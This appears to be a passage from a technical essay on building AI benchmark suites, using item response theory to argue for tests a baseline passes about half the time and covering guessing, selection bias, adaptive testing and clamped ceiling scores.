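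How informative a test is depends on its slope as well as its pass rate. If a faulty grader passes half of all attempts at random, every model has a pass rate of 50 percent, but the test's slope and information are both zero. A steep slope can also compensate for a poor match in difficulty. A test with a slope of 1.5 and a pass rate of 85 percent has an information of 0.29, compared with 0.25 for a test with a slope of 1 and a pass rate of 50 percent.

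The weakest premise is the S-curve. The common versions of the theory all assume a single underlying ability (Harris, 2025). But a coding agent may need to read documentation, write code and recover from errors, and a new checkpoint can get better at one of these and worse at another. Ndzomga measured how strongly agents' results on one task correlate with their results on another task in the same benchmark. The average correlation ranged from 0.03 on Online Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, to 0.30 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work on the command line. These figures are low partly because of noise, since most of the benchmarks recorded only one attempt per task, but they are low enough that a single ability is only a rough approximation. The theory is safer to apply to a suite of similar tests than to a mixture of unrelated ones.

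### The objection that random error is largest at 50 percent

A given change in ability moves the score much more at 50 percent than at 95 percent. This outweighs the larger standard error at 50 percent, which is 3.5 points on a suite of 200 tests, compared with 1.5 points at 95 percent.

Suppose that a new checkpoint is 0.4 logits better than the baseline.

| | Baseline at 50 | Baseline at 95 |
|---|---|---|
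| New checkpoint's expected score | 59.9 | 96.6 |
| Gain in points | 9.9 | 1.6 |
| Standard error of the difference | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Gain in standard errors | 2.0 | 0.8 |

Moving the baseline from 50 to 95 percent cuts the random error by a factor of 2.5 but the gain by a factor of 6.2, so the developer would need roughly six times as many tests, or about 1,250, to detect the same improvement equally well. A loss of 0.4 logits from 95 percent is somewhat easier to detect than a gain, at about 1.0 standard errors, but the same loss from 50 percent is 2.0 standard errors.

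In a suite of 200 tests, a fall of ten passes stands out more clearly from chance when the baseline scores near 100 percent than when it scores near 50 percent, but it also takes a much larger loss of ability to produce. On the S-curve, a fall from 195 passes to 185 is a loss of 1.15 logits, while a fall from 100 to 90 is a loss of only 0.20. A score near 100 percent is still better for a regression suite meant to catch faults that the S-curve doesn't describe, such as a checkpoint that can no longer call one particular tool. If ten tests need the tool and the baseline almost always passed them, the score drops by about 5 points, with very little noise. If the baseline passed each of them half the time, the score drops by only 2.5 points, with much more noise.

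Experiments on real training runs support the answer to the noise objection. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) tested six language models on six benchmarks, using 61 to 94 checkpoints of each model. For each training run, they added up the rises and falls between neighbouring checkpoints and divided by the net change, so a perfectly steady improvement would give about 1. With 100 randomly chosen tests scored by pass rate, the result was 19.8. Using item response theory to estimate ability from random tests lowered it only to 17.8. When they chose the most informative tests for each checkpoint's estimated ability, it fell to 6.1.

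Noise fell because the tests were fitted to the checkpoint, not because of item response theory alone. TinyBenchmarks, an earlier method that uses the theory to pick 100 fixed tests, had a noise figure of 30.5, worse than random choice. A developer with a fixed suite should expect a smaller benefit, because the suite fits the baseline but not every later checkpoint. The method that fits tests to the checkpoint also favours tests with steep slopes, so some of the reduction comes from better tests rather than better-matched difficulty.

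### Two suites that both score 50

A baseline can score 50 percent on a suite that is almost useless for detecting small changes in ability. On a suite of 200 tests, the baseline would average 50 percent if it had an even chance of passing each test, but it would also score 50 percent if it always passed half the tests and always failed the rest. In the second case, the probability p of passing any given test is 0 or 1, so p(1 − p) is zero for every test and the suite gives no information about small changes in ability.

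In practice, "always" and "never" might mean 99 percent and 1 percent. A gain of 0.4 logits then raises the score from 50 to 50.4, less than one extra test passed, while the same gain on the first suite raises it to 59.9. The second suite would need about 25 times as many tests to detect the gain equally well. A very large improvement would still raise its score noticeably, since a checkpoint that gained 4.6 logits would pass the harder tests half the time.

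A developer who prefers suites with steady scores would pick the second suite, because its score varies by only 0.7 points from run to run, compared with 3.5 on the first.

A simple formula covers the cases in between. If the baseline's average chance of passing is m, and V is the variance of its chances across the tests, then

average of p(1 − p) = m(1 − m) − V

Both suites have an m of 0.5. The first has a V of 0 and an average of 0.25, while the second has a V of 0.25 and an average of 0. If the baseline's chances of passing are spread evenly from 0 to 1, V is 1/12 and the average is about 0.167, so 200 such tests are about as useful as 133 tests that the baseline has a 50 percent chance of passing. The score measures only m, but repeated attempts at each test also measure V.

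*Evaluating More with Less* (2026) collects outcomes from ten benchmarks for agents and finds that the median failure rate across agents ranges from 27.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified to 76.7 percent on CORE-Bench Hard. The corresponding pass rates are about 73 and 23 percent. By the formula, tests with those pass rates would provide 79 and 71 percent of the maximum information if every task were equally hard for the agent, and less if difficulty varied.

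Real collections contain many tests that a given model never passes. In *SPEED-RL* (2025), two small mathematics models each made 50 attempts at 1,000 problems from a training set. The 1.5-billion-parameter model never solved about 34 percent of them, and the 7-billion-parameter model never solved 25.8 percent. The coding model that Bjarnason and his co-authors ran on SWE-bench Verified solved roughly 37 percent of tasks in some but not all of five attempts. Most of the information about small changes would come from those tasks.

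### Multiple-choice tests

Lucky guesses change the best pass rate for multiple-choice tests. Item response theory handles them with a guessing rate c, which lifts the bottom of the S-curve from 0 to c:

p = c + (1 − c)/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Zhou and colleagues give a general formula for information that allows for guessing and also for questions that even the best models sometimes fail. Without that second complication, it becomes

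I = a² × (p − c)²(1 − p) / ((1 − c)² × p)

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero leaves 2p² − p − c = 0, and the solution is

best pass rate = (1 + sqrt(1 + 8c))/4

With no guessing, this is 50 percent again. With four options, it is about 68 percent.

| Type of question | Guessing rate | Best pass rate | Maximum information, relative to a test without guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free answer | 0% | 50% | 100% |
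| Ten options | 10% | 59% | 82% |
| Four options | 25% | 68% | 62% |
| True or false | 50% | 81% | 36% |

A four-option question measures the baseline's ability best when its difficulty is slightly below that ability. When the two are equal, the raw pass rate is 62.5 percent, or 50 percent after correcting for guessing. On harder questions, more of the passes are lucky, and a lucky pass is not evidence of ability. Easier questions reduce the share of lucky passes, but beyond some point the score gets too close to its ceiling for this to be worthwhile.

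A developer who wants the baseline at 50 percent on multiple-choice tests should aim for 50 percent after correcting for guessing. A four-option question gives 97 percent of its maximum information at that score, but only 72 percent at a raw score of 50 percent. The exact target isn't worth much effort, since models that can rule out one or two options guess correctly more than a quarter of the time. Replacing multiple-choice questions with free-answer ones is more useful where a grader can check the answers. Even at the best difficulty, a developer needs about 323 four-option questions to get as much information as 200 questions that can't be guessed.

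### Other targets for difficulty

Some developers prefer a baseline near zero because the suite will last longer. This is the reasoning behind Anthropic's advice to start capability evals at a low pass rate, and it makes sense when tests are expensive to write and models improve quickly. But the suite then measures poorly at the start. At 5 percent, each test gives about a fifth of the maximum information, and a baseline of 10 passes out of 200 leaves almost no room for a lower score. In the extreme case Ho and colleagues describe, the original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0 percent on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 is far more capable. They also suspect that their estimates for the newest benchmarks are too high, because most models still score on the flat part of the curve.

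Starting at about 30 percent is a modest compromise. It provides 16 percent less information at the baseline than starting at 50 percent, but a model then has to gain 2.6 logits to reach 85 percent instead of 1.7. If ability rises at a steady rate, the suite stays useful for about 50 percent longer. This is worthwhile for a public benchmark that has to last for years, but less so for a laboratory that can write new tests every few months.

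Another option is to include items of varied difficulty so that the suite can measure many different models. In a simulated training run by Hofmann and his co-authors, the most informative items in HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models complete descriptions of everyday situations, shifted from very easy to very hard as the model improved, so no single level of difficulty suits a whole training run. Truong and Koyejo similarly find, using a simulated pool of 200 items, that when a fixed test has to cover a wide range of abilities, the best selection includes items from across that range.

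Suppose that all tests have a slope of 1 and that their difficulties are spread evenly from 3 logits below the baseline to 3 logits above it. The baseline still scores 50 percent, but the suite gives only 60 percent as much information about it as a suite with all its tests concentrated at the baseline's level. For a checkpoint 3 logits better than the baseline, the spread suite gives 1.8 times as much information as the concentrated one. The two suites are equally informative about a checkpoint that passes about 85 percent of the concentrated suite. For checkpoints between the baseline and that level, the concentrated suite is better for comparisons with the baseline.

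Ndzomga tested the choice on eight agent benchmarks by checking whether a subset of the tasks ranked the agents in the same order as the full benchmark. Tasks that earlier agents had passed 30 to 70 percent of the time did best, with an average rank correlation of 0.91. A selection spread evenly over difficulty reached 0.875, a random one 0.816 and the hardest tasks only 0.638. The easiest tasks scored a surprisingly high 0.894, largely because several benchmarks are so hard that even their easiest tasks are moderately difficult.

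These pass rates are averages over many agents, but a developer with one baseline needs to know how often that baseline passes each task. If half the agents always pass a task and the other half never do, its pass rate is 50 percent and it helps rank the group. If the developer's baseline always passes, however, the task can't show a small gain. The experiment therefore supports medium difficulty more directly for leaderboards than for comparing checkpoints.

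Spreading tasks across difficulty levels has more support when the aim is to predict a model's score on a larger benchmark. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) warns that choosing tasks only for how informative they are tends to select overly hard tasks that resemble one another, which makes the prediction worse. Its method divides the tasks into bands of difficulty, then picks the most informative ones within each band. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of how fast agents operate a computer, compares ways to choose 32 tasks from the larger OSWorld benchmark. Random selection within difficulty bands missed the full score by an average of 5.08 percentage points, compared with 8.08 for a method inspired by item response theory. That method had data from only eight agents in each trial, so the result may reflect the shortage of data more than a fault in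 the theory.

Adaptive testing avoids a fixed difficulty. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) describes a version in which the next task is always the one with the highest expected a² × p(1 − p) at the model's current estimated ability. This is efficient, but two checkpoints may be given different tests, and the developer then can't compare them test by test, which would make small differences easier to detect.

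A developer may care less about change from the baseline than about whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, for example in planning a cyberattack. The baseline then no longer needs to score near 50 percent. Under Truong and Koyejo's principle of maximizing information over the range of ability that matters, the developer should choose tests that a model exactly at the danger threshold would pass half the time. A baseline 3 logits below the threshold would score only about 5 percent on such a suite, but this is acceptable because the suite is most precise at the threshold. A model there would have a standard error of 0.14 logits, compared with 0.33 on a suite of the same size matched to the baseline. The developer can run both suites, and the difference between them will matter less as the baseline approaches the threshold.

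### The parallel in reinforcement learning

The same expression, p(1 − p), appears in the training of language models. In reinforcement learning with automatic graders, a model attempts a problem several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) explains that when every attempt has the same result, training gets no signal about which one was better. Developers therefore often discard problems that the model always or never solves. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026) compares this practice to item response theory, in which a question that everyone passes or everyone fails cannot distinguish between test takers.

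In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) worked out how the signal depends on the pass rate, p. They proved that the best possible trained model differs from the starting model on a given problem by at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. This bound is largest at a pass rate of 50 percent, but because it is only a lower bound, it doesn't prove that 50 percent is the best pass rate in practice.

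They then tested the idea on Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each mathematics problem, and the researchers kept only the problems whose pass rate fell within a chosen range. They scored each trained model by its average across five mathematics benchmarks.

| Problems kept for training | Average score |
|---|---|
| All | 26.3% |
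| Passed more than 0% and less than 100% of the time | 27.3% |
| Between 10% and 90% | 28.4% |
| Between 20% and 80% | 29.8% |
| Between 30% and 70% | 30.1% |
| Between 40% and 60% | 29.9% |

Filters that removed only hard problems or only easy ones led to scores between 23.8 and 25.9 percent, lower than with no filter. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the band from 30 to 70 percent raised the average from 39.6 to 41.8. The narrowest band needed the fewest training steps to beat the unfiltered model's best result, but took longer overall because the model had to make many more attempts to find enough suitable problems.

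The gain over unfiltered training is fairly convincing, since all five bands improved on it. The order of the three narrowest bands is less convincing because one more correct answer on AIME, one of the five benchmarks, would raise the five-benchmark average by 0.7 points, more than the gap between those bands. AIME scores move in steps of about 3.3 points, which suggests a set of 30 problems. All the experiments used mathematics problems, so results on other kinds of task could differ.

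Bae and colleagues also tried choosing the problems once, before training began. When they kept the problems that the starting model solved 20 to 80 percent of the time, the final average was 26.3 percent, the same as with no filter. When they updated the selection throughout training, using the same range, the average was 29.8 percent. Choosing once based on a larger model's pass rates gave 28.4 percent, perhaps because problems of medium difficulty for the stronger model came within the smaller one's reach as it improved.

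## Choosing tests so that the baseline passes about half

To build a suite of 200 tests that the baseline passes about half the time, a developer writes several times as many, runs the baseline on all of them and keeps the ones of medium difficulty. The developer then has to run the baseline again on the selected tests, because the results used to select them are a biased measure of its ability.

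### The procedure

1. Write a large pool of candidate tests. If the baseline never passes a third of them, as happened with the smaller model in *SPEED-RL*, and its chances on the rest vary evenly from 0 to 1, about 700 candidates will yield 200 usable tests.
2. Run the baseline about ten times on every candidate, with the same scaffold, time limit and temperature that later checkpoints will have.
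3. Estimate the baseline's pass rate on each test as the share of attempts that passed.
4. Inspect the tests that it always passed or never passed for faults.
5. Select 200 tests from those with three to seven passes, keeping the mix of skills that the suite should cover.
6. Run the baseline about ten more times on the selected tests, and set the earlier results aside.
7. Fix the scale, using only the new runs as the baseline's result.

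Test writers can't skip the second step by judging difficulty themselves. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives difficulty estimates for the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, based on the answers of 22 models. These estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels the question writers had assigned.

Ten attempts give a rough estimate of a test's pass rate, but it is enough for sorting. If the baseline passes a test half the time, the estimate has a standard error of 16 points, and the test has an 89 percent chance of getting three to seven passes. That chance falls to 32 percent if the true pass rate is 80 percent, and to 7 percent if it is 90 percent.

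Inspection matters most for the tests that the baseline never passes, because broken tests are concentrated among them. Suppose 3 percent of all tests are broken, so even a correct solution fails them, and the baseline always passes 80 percent of the sound tests and never passes the rest. Broken tests then make up 13 percent of the tests it never passes. A quick check is to give the grader a known correct solution, which should pass, and an empty one, which should fail. Ten failures in a row don't prove that a test is impossible, since a test that the baseline passes 26 percent of the time will produce them about one time in twenty. The developer can put sound tests that always pass into a regression suite and save sound tests that never pass for a later, harder suite.

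If the new runs average 48 percent, the developer can accept that score or assign it the value 50. Swapping tests until the average is exactly 50 would be a mistake unless the developer runs the baseline again afterwards, because each swap is another choice based partly on chance results.

### Why the baseline needs a fresh run

If a baseline has a 50 percent chance of passing each of 400 tests, it will fail about 200 of them on a single run. If the developer keeps only those 200, the baseline's recorded score on them is 0, but it will score about 50 percent on the next run without any change to the model. A new checkpoint that is no better than the baseline would also score about 50 percent, and the developer would wrongly attribute the 50-point gain to training.

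Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean. A result chosen because it was extreme is partly due to luck, and the luck doesn't repeat. Choosing tests from the middle of the range reduces the effect but doesn't always remove it. If the pool is hard for the baseline, many of the tests it seems to pass half the time are harder tests on which it was lucky.

The size of the effect depends on the pool and the number of attempts. If true pass rates in the pool follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b, then a test with k passes in n attempts has an expected true pass rate of

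(k + a)/(n + a + b)

In a pool with a = 1 and b = 4, the average pass rate is 20 percent and very few tests are easy. The developer selects tests on which the baseline's recorded average is 50 percent.

| Attempts per test | Recorded score | Expected score on a fresh run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 25 |
| 4 | 50 | 33 |
| 10 | 50 | 40 |
| 20 | 50 | 44 |
| 50 | 50 | 47 |

With ten attempts per test, the developer would have to choose tests with an average of 6.5 passes for the baseline to score 50 percent on new attempts. In practice, the distribution of pass rates in the pool is uncertain, so it is easier to select tests, measure the baseline again and replace some tests if the score is far from 50 percent.

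Choosing test questions because a model failed them can produce an apparent improvement. Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to predict what short computer programs would print. The first exam used 889 programs whose output the model had failed to predict in all four attempts. After one round of training, four separately trained versions got between 92 and 131 of them right, compared with 12 for the original model. Schröder then drew a fresh exam of 2,340 programs without regard to the model's answers. The original model scored 8.3 percent on it and the four trained versions averaged 8.7 percent, well within the margin of error. Two more rounds of training raised the average to 16.7 percent.

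On the fresh exam, accuracy after the first round fell by 37.1 percentage points on programs that the original model had answered correctly and rose by 3.8 points on the much larger number it had missed, so the two changes almost cancelled out. The first exam contained hardly any programs that the original model could answer, so its score reflected the gains and almost none of the losses. Schröder concludes that the first round's apparent gain came largely from selection. Selection is probably not the whole explanation, because accuracy on missed programs rose by about 12 points on the first exam and only 3.8 on the fresh one. The fresh exam also covered more types of program, and earlier results on the first exam had guided the design of the training.

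### How Humanity's Last Exam filtered its questions

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a well-known case of filtering questions against current models, though its organizers wanted a very low score, not one near 50 percent. Nearly 1,000 subject experts contributed questions, with a prize pool of $500,000. Before anyone could submit a question, the system tested it on leading models, using four for questions with images and the same four plus two more for text-only questions. A question with a short exact answer went forward only if every model got it wrong. For multiple-choice questions, one model could be right, to allow for a lucky guess. Of more than 70,000 logged attempts, about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers, and the public set has 2,500.

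The same models then scored above zero on the finished exam.

| Model | Used as a filter | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | No | 8.5% |
| o3-mini, high setting (text questions only) | No | 13.4% |

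Phan and colleagues attribute the nonzero scores to noise in the models' answers. A model that fails a question once may guess it correctly the next time, and on multiple-choice questions it may have done worse than chance during the filtering. Arithmetic supports this, since six models that each have a 20 percent chance of answering a question correctly will all fail it 26 percent of the time if their results are independent. The organizers left such questions in instead of filtering again. They caution that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress, and that the lowest score a model of a given ability can get on the exam is still unknown.

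The filter also let through faulty questions, since every model fails a question whose answer key is wrong. Reviewers did not have to verify a solution fully if doing so would take more than five minutes. After two rounds of audits, the organizers estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4 percent of the public set. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of the exam, reports that the accuracy of eight newer models rose by an average of 30 to 40 percentage points after revision on questions where the wording or the answer had been wrong.

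Newer models can score near 50 percent on part of the exam. *FUSE* (2026), a paper on picking the best of several responses, used a 649-question subset that left out questions with no correct responses, because no selection method could succeed on them. A single attempt was correct 52.1 percent of the time. That figure is slightly too high if the same responses were used both to exclude questions and to calculate the score, but with 50 responses per question the error would be small.

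### Bias against the model used as the filter

Running the baseline again on the selected tests corrects for luck but not for the baseline's particular weaknesses. Suppose the baseline always passes 800 tests in a pool of 1,000 and always fails the other 200. To bring its score down to 50, the developer selects 100 tests from each group. A second checkpoint also passes 800 tests in the pool, including 700 that the baseline passes and 100 that it fails. On the selected suite, the baseline scores 50 on every run, and the second checkpoint scores about 69. The two are equally capable across the pool, so the 19-point difference comes entirely from the choice of tests.

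The bias reverses if the pool is too hard. If the baseline and a second checkpoint each pass 200 of the 1,000 tests, with 100 in common, the second checkpoint scores about 31 on a suite where the baseline scores 50. If both pass half of the pool, the bias disappears, because the suite then has the same proportions of baseline successes and failures as the pool. The best protection is therefore to write candidate tests of roughly the right difficulty, so that less selection is needed.

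Even checkpoints with identical training data pass different tests. When Schröder repeated the final round of training with the same data and a different random seed, one of the new models answered 87 programs that its counterpart missed and missed 57 that its counterpart answered. Average accuracy over the four pairs was nearly the same, at 16.7 and 16.9 percent. Filtering a suite on one of these models would have put that model at a disadvantage against its counterpart.

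The size of this bias in Humanity's Last Exam is hard to determine. The four filter models in the table average 4.9 percent and the other four average 7.9, which is consistent with the bias. But three of the other four produce long reasoning before they answer, compared with only one of the filter models, and models that do this generally scored higher. Grok 2, the only model outside the filter that doesn't reason this way, scored lower than two of the filter models that also don't.

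One remedy is to select tests by their average pass rate across several models, such as earlier checkpoints and models from other training runs, so that the selection doesn't depend on one model's weaknesses. The baseline may then score 45 or 55 on the suite instead of 50, which loses very little information. By contrast, Humanity's Last Exam required every model to fail, which selects for the weaknesses of all the filter models at once.

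Using separate runs for selection and norming removes the part of the bias that comes from luck. To detect the rest, the developer can set aside a random part of the pool, perhaps 100 tests, before looking at any results. In the example with two equally capable checkpoints, both would score about 80 on the held-out tests, which would show that selection caused the 19-point gap. The held-out tests must not go through the filter. Humanity's Last Exam has a private set of questions for detecting models that have overfitted to the public ones, but developers can't use that set to detect bias from the filter if its questions went through the same filter.

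### Adaptive selection

Fluid Benchmarking, the adaptive method Hofmann and colleagues used to cut the noise in training curves, needs a difficulty and a slope for every question before it can start. The researchers estimated these from the public results of 102 language models, separately for each of the six benchmarks. They left out the six models they planned to test and their close relatives, so the tested models had no influence on the difficulties.

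Every evaluation starts with the same question. Each later question is the unused one that gives the most information at the model's current estimated ability, so the next question is usually easier after a wrong answer and harder after a right one. The test ends after a set number of questions or when the estimate is precise enough. In one demonstration, it ended once the standard error was smaller than the average gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard, which took about 20 questions early in training and more than 80 midway through.

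To check whether the results carried over to other benchmarks, the researchers compared each model's rank on one benchmark with its rank on another that tests similar skills (HellaSwag and WinoGrande, for example). The table gives the average difference in rank, so lower is better.

| Questions | Random questions, pass rate | Random questions, estimated ability | Adaptive questions, estimated ability |
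|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

This improvement, unlike the reduction in noise, came mostly from estimating ability instead of counting passes. With 500 questions the three methods perform similarly, so a developer who can run a large suite on every checkpoint has less to gain.

The method also avoids many faulty questions, because a question with an incorrect answer key tends to have a shallow slope. On MMLU, sets of 100 random questions contained an average of 0.75 mislabelled questions, compared with 0.01 for adaptive sets. The method can also detect improvement after the pass rate has levelled off. Over the last 30 percent of one model's training, its pass rate on 500 random HellaSwag questions fluctuated around the same level while its estimated ability kept rising.

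Under adaptive selection, nearly every checkpoint passes about half of its questions, so a pass rate of 50 percent no longer distinguishes the baseline from its successors. The developer has to report estimated ability instead, and can set the baseline's estimate to 50. The larger obstacle is that few developers have results from 102 models on a private suite, and the difficulty estimates go out of date. Hofmann and colleagues point out that the questions none of the 102 models could answer all get the same maximum difficulty, so the method can't tell these questions apart when a stronger model arrives.

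### Selection by signal and noise

Heineman and colleagues propose using a benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio to tell whether its results are random, which pass rates alone don't reveal. The signal is the difference between the best and worst scores among models trained with similar amounts of computing power, divided by those models' mean score. The noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, divided by the mean of those scores.

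Suppose that ten comparable models pass between 63 and 137 of the suite's 200 tests, with a mean of 100, and that the last checkpoints of a training run average 100, with a standard deviation of 12. The signal is then 0.74, the noise is 0.12 and the signal-to-noise ratio is about 6.

The researchers tested whether this ratio predicts good decisions, using models trained on 25 different collections of text. For each pair of collections, they checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better billion-parameter model. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs for which it did, and guessing would get 50 percent. Across benchmarks, the ratio correlated with decision accuracy at 0.79. Neither signal nor noise alone showed this correlation. HellaSwag, for example, has little noise but also little signal, because the models' scores on it are close together.

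A single test is too small for this calculation, but a developer can group tests by skill or source and drop the groups with the lowest ratios. Heineman and colleagues ranked the subjects of MMLU this way and found that using only the top 16 gave a higher ratio than the full benchmark and raised decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. The true gain may be smaller, because they appear to have used the same models to choose the subjects and to measure the gain. Low ratios may also indicate faulty questions. Of the 20 subjects in which at least 5 percent of questions had errors, ten were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This evidence is only suggestive, because MMLU has 57 subjects and about seven such matches would be expected by chance.

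Replacing pass or fail with a continuous measure, bits per byte, brought a larger improvement. Bits per byte measures how improbable the text of the correct answer is under the model, so it can improve before the model produces that answer. The table shows how well results from models with 150 million parameters predicted the ranking of models with a billion.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
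|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |

The gains are largest where small models nearly always fail. But the measure requires a reference answer in words or code, and many tests for agents accept any series of actions that achieves the goal. For those tests, a simpler step is to average scores over checkpoints. Using the mean score of the last few checkpoints instead of the final one, for both small and large models, raised decision accuracy on the 30-benchmark average from 68.9 to 71.3 percent. A developer can define the baseline the same way so the scale doesn't depend on one unusually good or bad checkpoint.

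### Accuracy on these tests and on tests like them

The precision of the final score depends on what the developer wants to conclude from it. The NIST publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the tests in the suite. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the tests of the same kind that the developer could have used.

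Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy often have the same estimate but different error bars. Miller separates two sources of error. Chance in the model's attempts affects both measures, while the choice of tests affects only generalized accuracy. If the baseline's chances of passing are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the 200 tests, the standard errors are as follows.

| Attempts per test | Standard error on these 200 tests | Standard error on all tests of this kind |
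|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 points | 3.5 points |
| 4 | 1.4 points | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 0.9 points | 2.2 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.0 points |

The usual formula for the standard error is valid for generalized accuracy but gives error bars that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. According to NIST, two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

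In the third round of Schröder's first exam, one model answered 93 programs that its predecessor had missed and missed 39 that its predecessor had answered. If the 889 programs are treated as independent, luck would produce such a result less than once in 500,000 times. But the programs came from only 25 templates, and an interval for the difference between the models that allowed for this included zero. The exam therefore showed that the model did better on these 889 programs, but not that it would do better on other programs of the same kind.

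Because the developer kept only tests of medium difficulty, a score on a calibrated suite estimates performance only on tests that would survive the same selection. A baseline that passes 80 percent of the original pool may score 50 on the suite, and the error bar around 50 doesn't account for that difference. To measure how well the model does on coding tasks in general, a developer needs a random sample of them, which the held-out part of the pool can provide if the pool was representative.

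Keller and colleagues also recommend generalized linear mixed models for estimating generalized accuracy. The simplest version adds a term for the model and a term for the test to get the logit of the chance of passing, and it treats the test terms as random draws from a normal distribution. This is close to item response theory with equal slopes. In an evaluation of 22 models on three benchmarks, the method gave accuracy estimates similar to those from simple averaging, with narrower error bars. The narrower bars depend on extra assumptions about how difficulty varies, which the developer should check against the data.

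The same statistical models separate inconsistency on a single test from differences between tests. NIST gives the example of two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, on which the tested AI models averaged about 83 percent. On questions about simple tables, the AI models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On questions about whether an argument is logically valid, they were less consistent on each question, and the questions differed less in difficulty. A developer can check a finished suite the same way. If most of the variation is between tests, the baseline's score of 50 comes largely from tests that it nearly always passes or nearly always fails, and the developer needs to revise the selection.

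## What a score at the ceiling can and cannot say

A baseline that scores 50 leaves later checkpoints room to improve, but if training goes well, some of them eventually reach the top of the scale. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its 2026 flagship model, claims scores at or near the ceiling on three benchmarks: 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9 percent on a set of games called ARC-AGI-3, and 100 percent on ExploitBench. Scores this similar can have several different causes.

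| Term | Meaning | Example with 200 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Clamped score | The formula cuts the score off at a limit | Every result from 136 passes up becomes 100 |
| Perfect raw score | The model passes every test | 200 passes |
| Saturation | The best models score near the top and differ by no more than chance | Five models pass between 194 and 197 tests |
| Noise ceiling | Broken tests limit what correct work can earn | Six tests reject correct solutions, so a flawless model passes 194 |

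### Clamped scores

If a developer uses the run-to-run standard deviation of 7.07 tests as the unit and caps standard scores at 100, every checkpoint that passes at least 136 of the 200 tests (68 percent) scores 100. With a standard deviation of 24 tests, a checkpoint that passes all 200 scores 92, so the cap never applies. A score of 100 on the first scale can therefore reflect a much weaker result than a score of 92 on the second.

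Clamping hides differences between checkpoints above the limit. A checkpoint with 190 passes and one with 140 both score 100, so the score would not show a drop of 50 passes.

Clamping scores at 100 distorts averages in two ways. When the developer averages repeated runs, clamping lowers the scores of very lucky runs but doesn't raise those of unlucky ones. A checkpoint that passes 136 tests on average, with the same chance of passing each one, would average about 101 without clamping and about 97 with it. When the developer averages several suites, clamping can reverse the ranking of two checkpoints. Suppose one checkpoint passes 107 of 200 coding tests and 178 of 200 mathematics tests, and another passes 128 of each. The first passes 29 more tests in total, but its clamped scores of 60 and 100 average 80, while the second averages 90.

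Clamping also makes steady progress look like a plateau. If five successive checkpoints pass 100, 120, 140, 160 and 180 tests, their clamped scores are 50, 78, 100, 100 and 100. A straight line fitted to these scores rises by about 12 points per checkpoint, although the unclamped scores rise by 28.

A developer can avoid these problems by keeping the number of passes and using that for comparisons. If only the clamped scores remain, a statistical method for censored data, such as Tobit regression, can treat each 100 as "100 or more". That avoids the false plateau but can't recover the differences between results that were clamped to 100.

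### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark with a clamped score. A model plays small turn-based games on a grid without being told the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and the score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with a person:

level score = (human actions/model actions)²

A model that needs 20 actions where the person needed 10 gets 25 percent for the level, and one that needs 100 gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. A level score can go up to 115 percent, which lets good play on one level make up for weaker play on another, but a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The highest possible score for a game is therefore 100 percent, however few actions the player needs.

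After the launch, on 14 April, ARC Prize raised the maximum score for a level from 100 to 115 percent and changed the human baseline from the second-best player on each level to the median player (*ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*, 2026). According to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, it raised the maximum because a player could beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one and still score below 100, since beating the baseline earned nothing extra.

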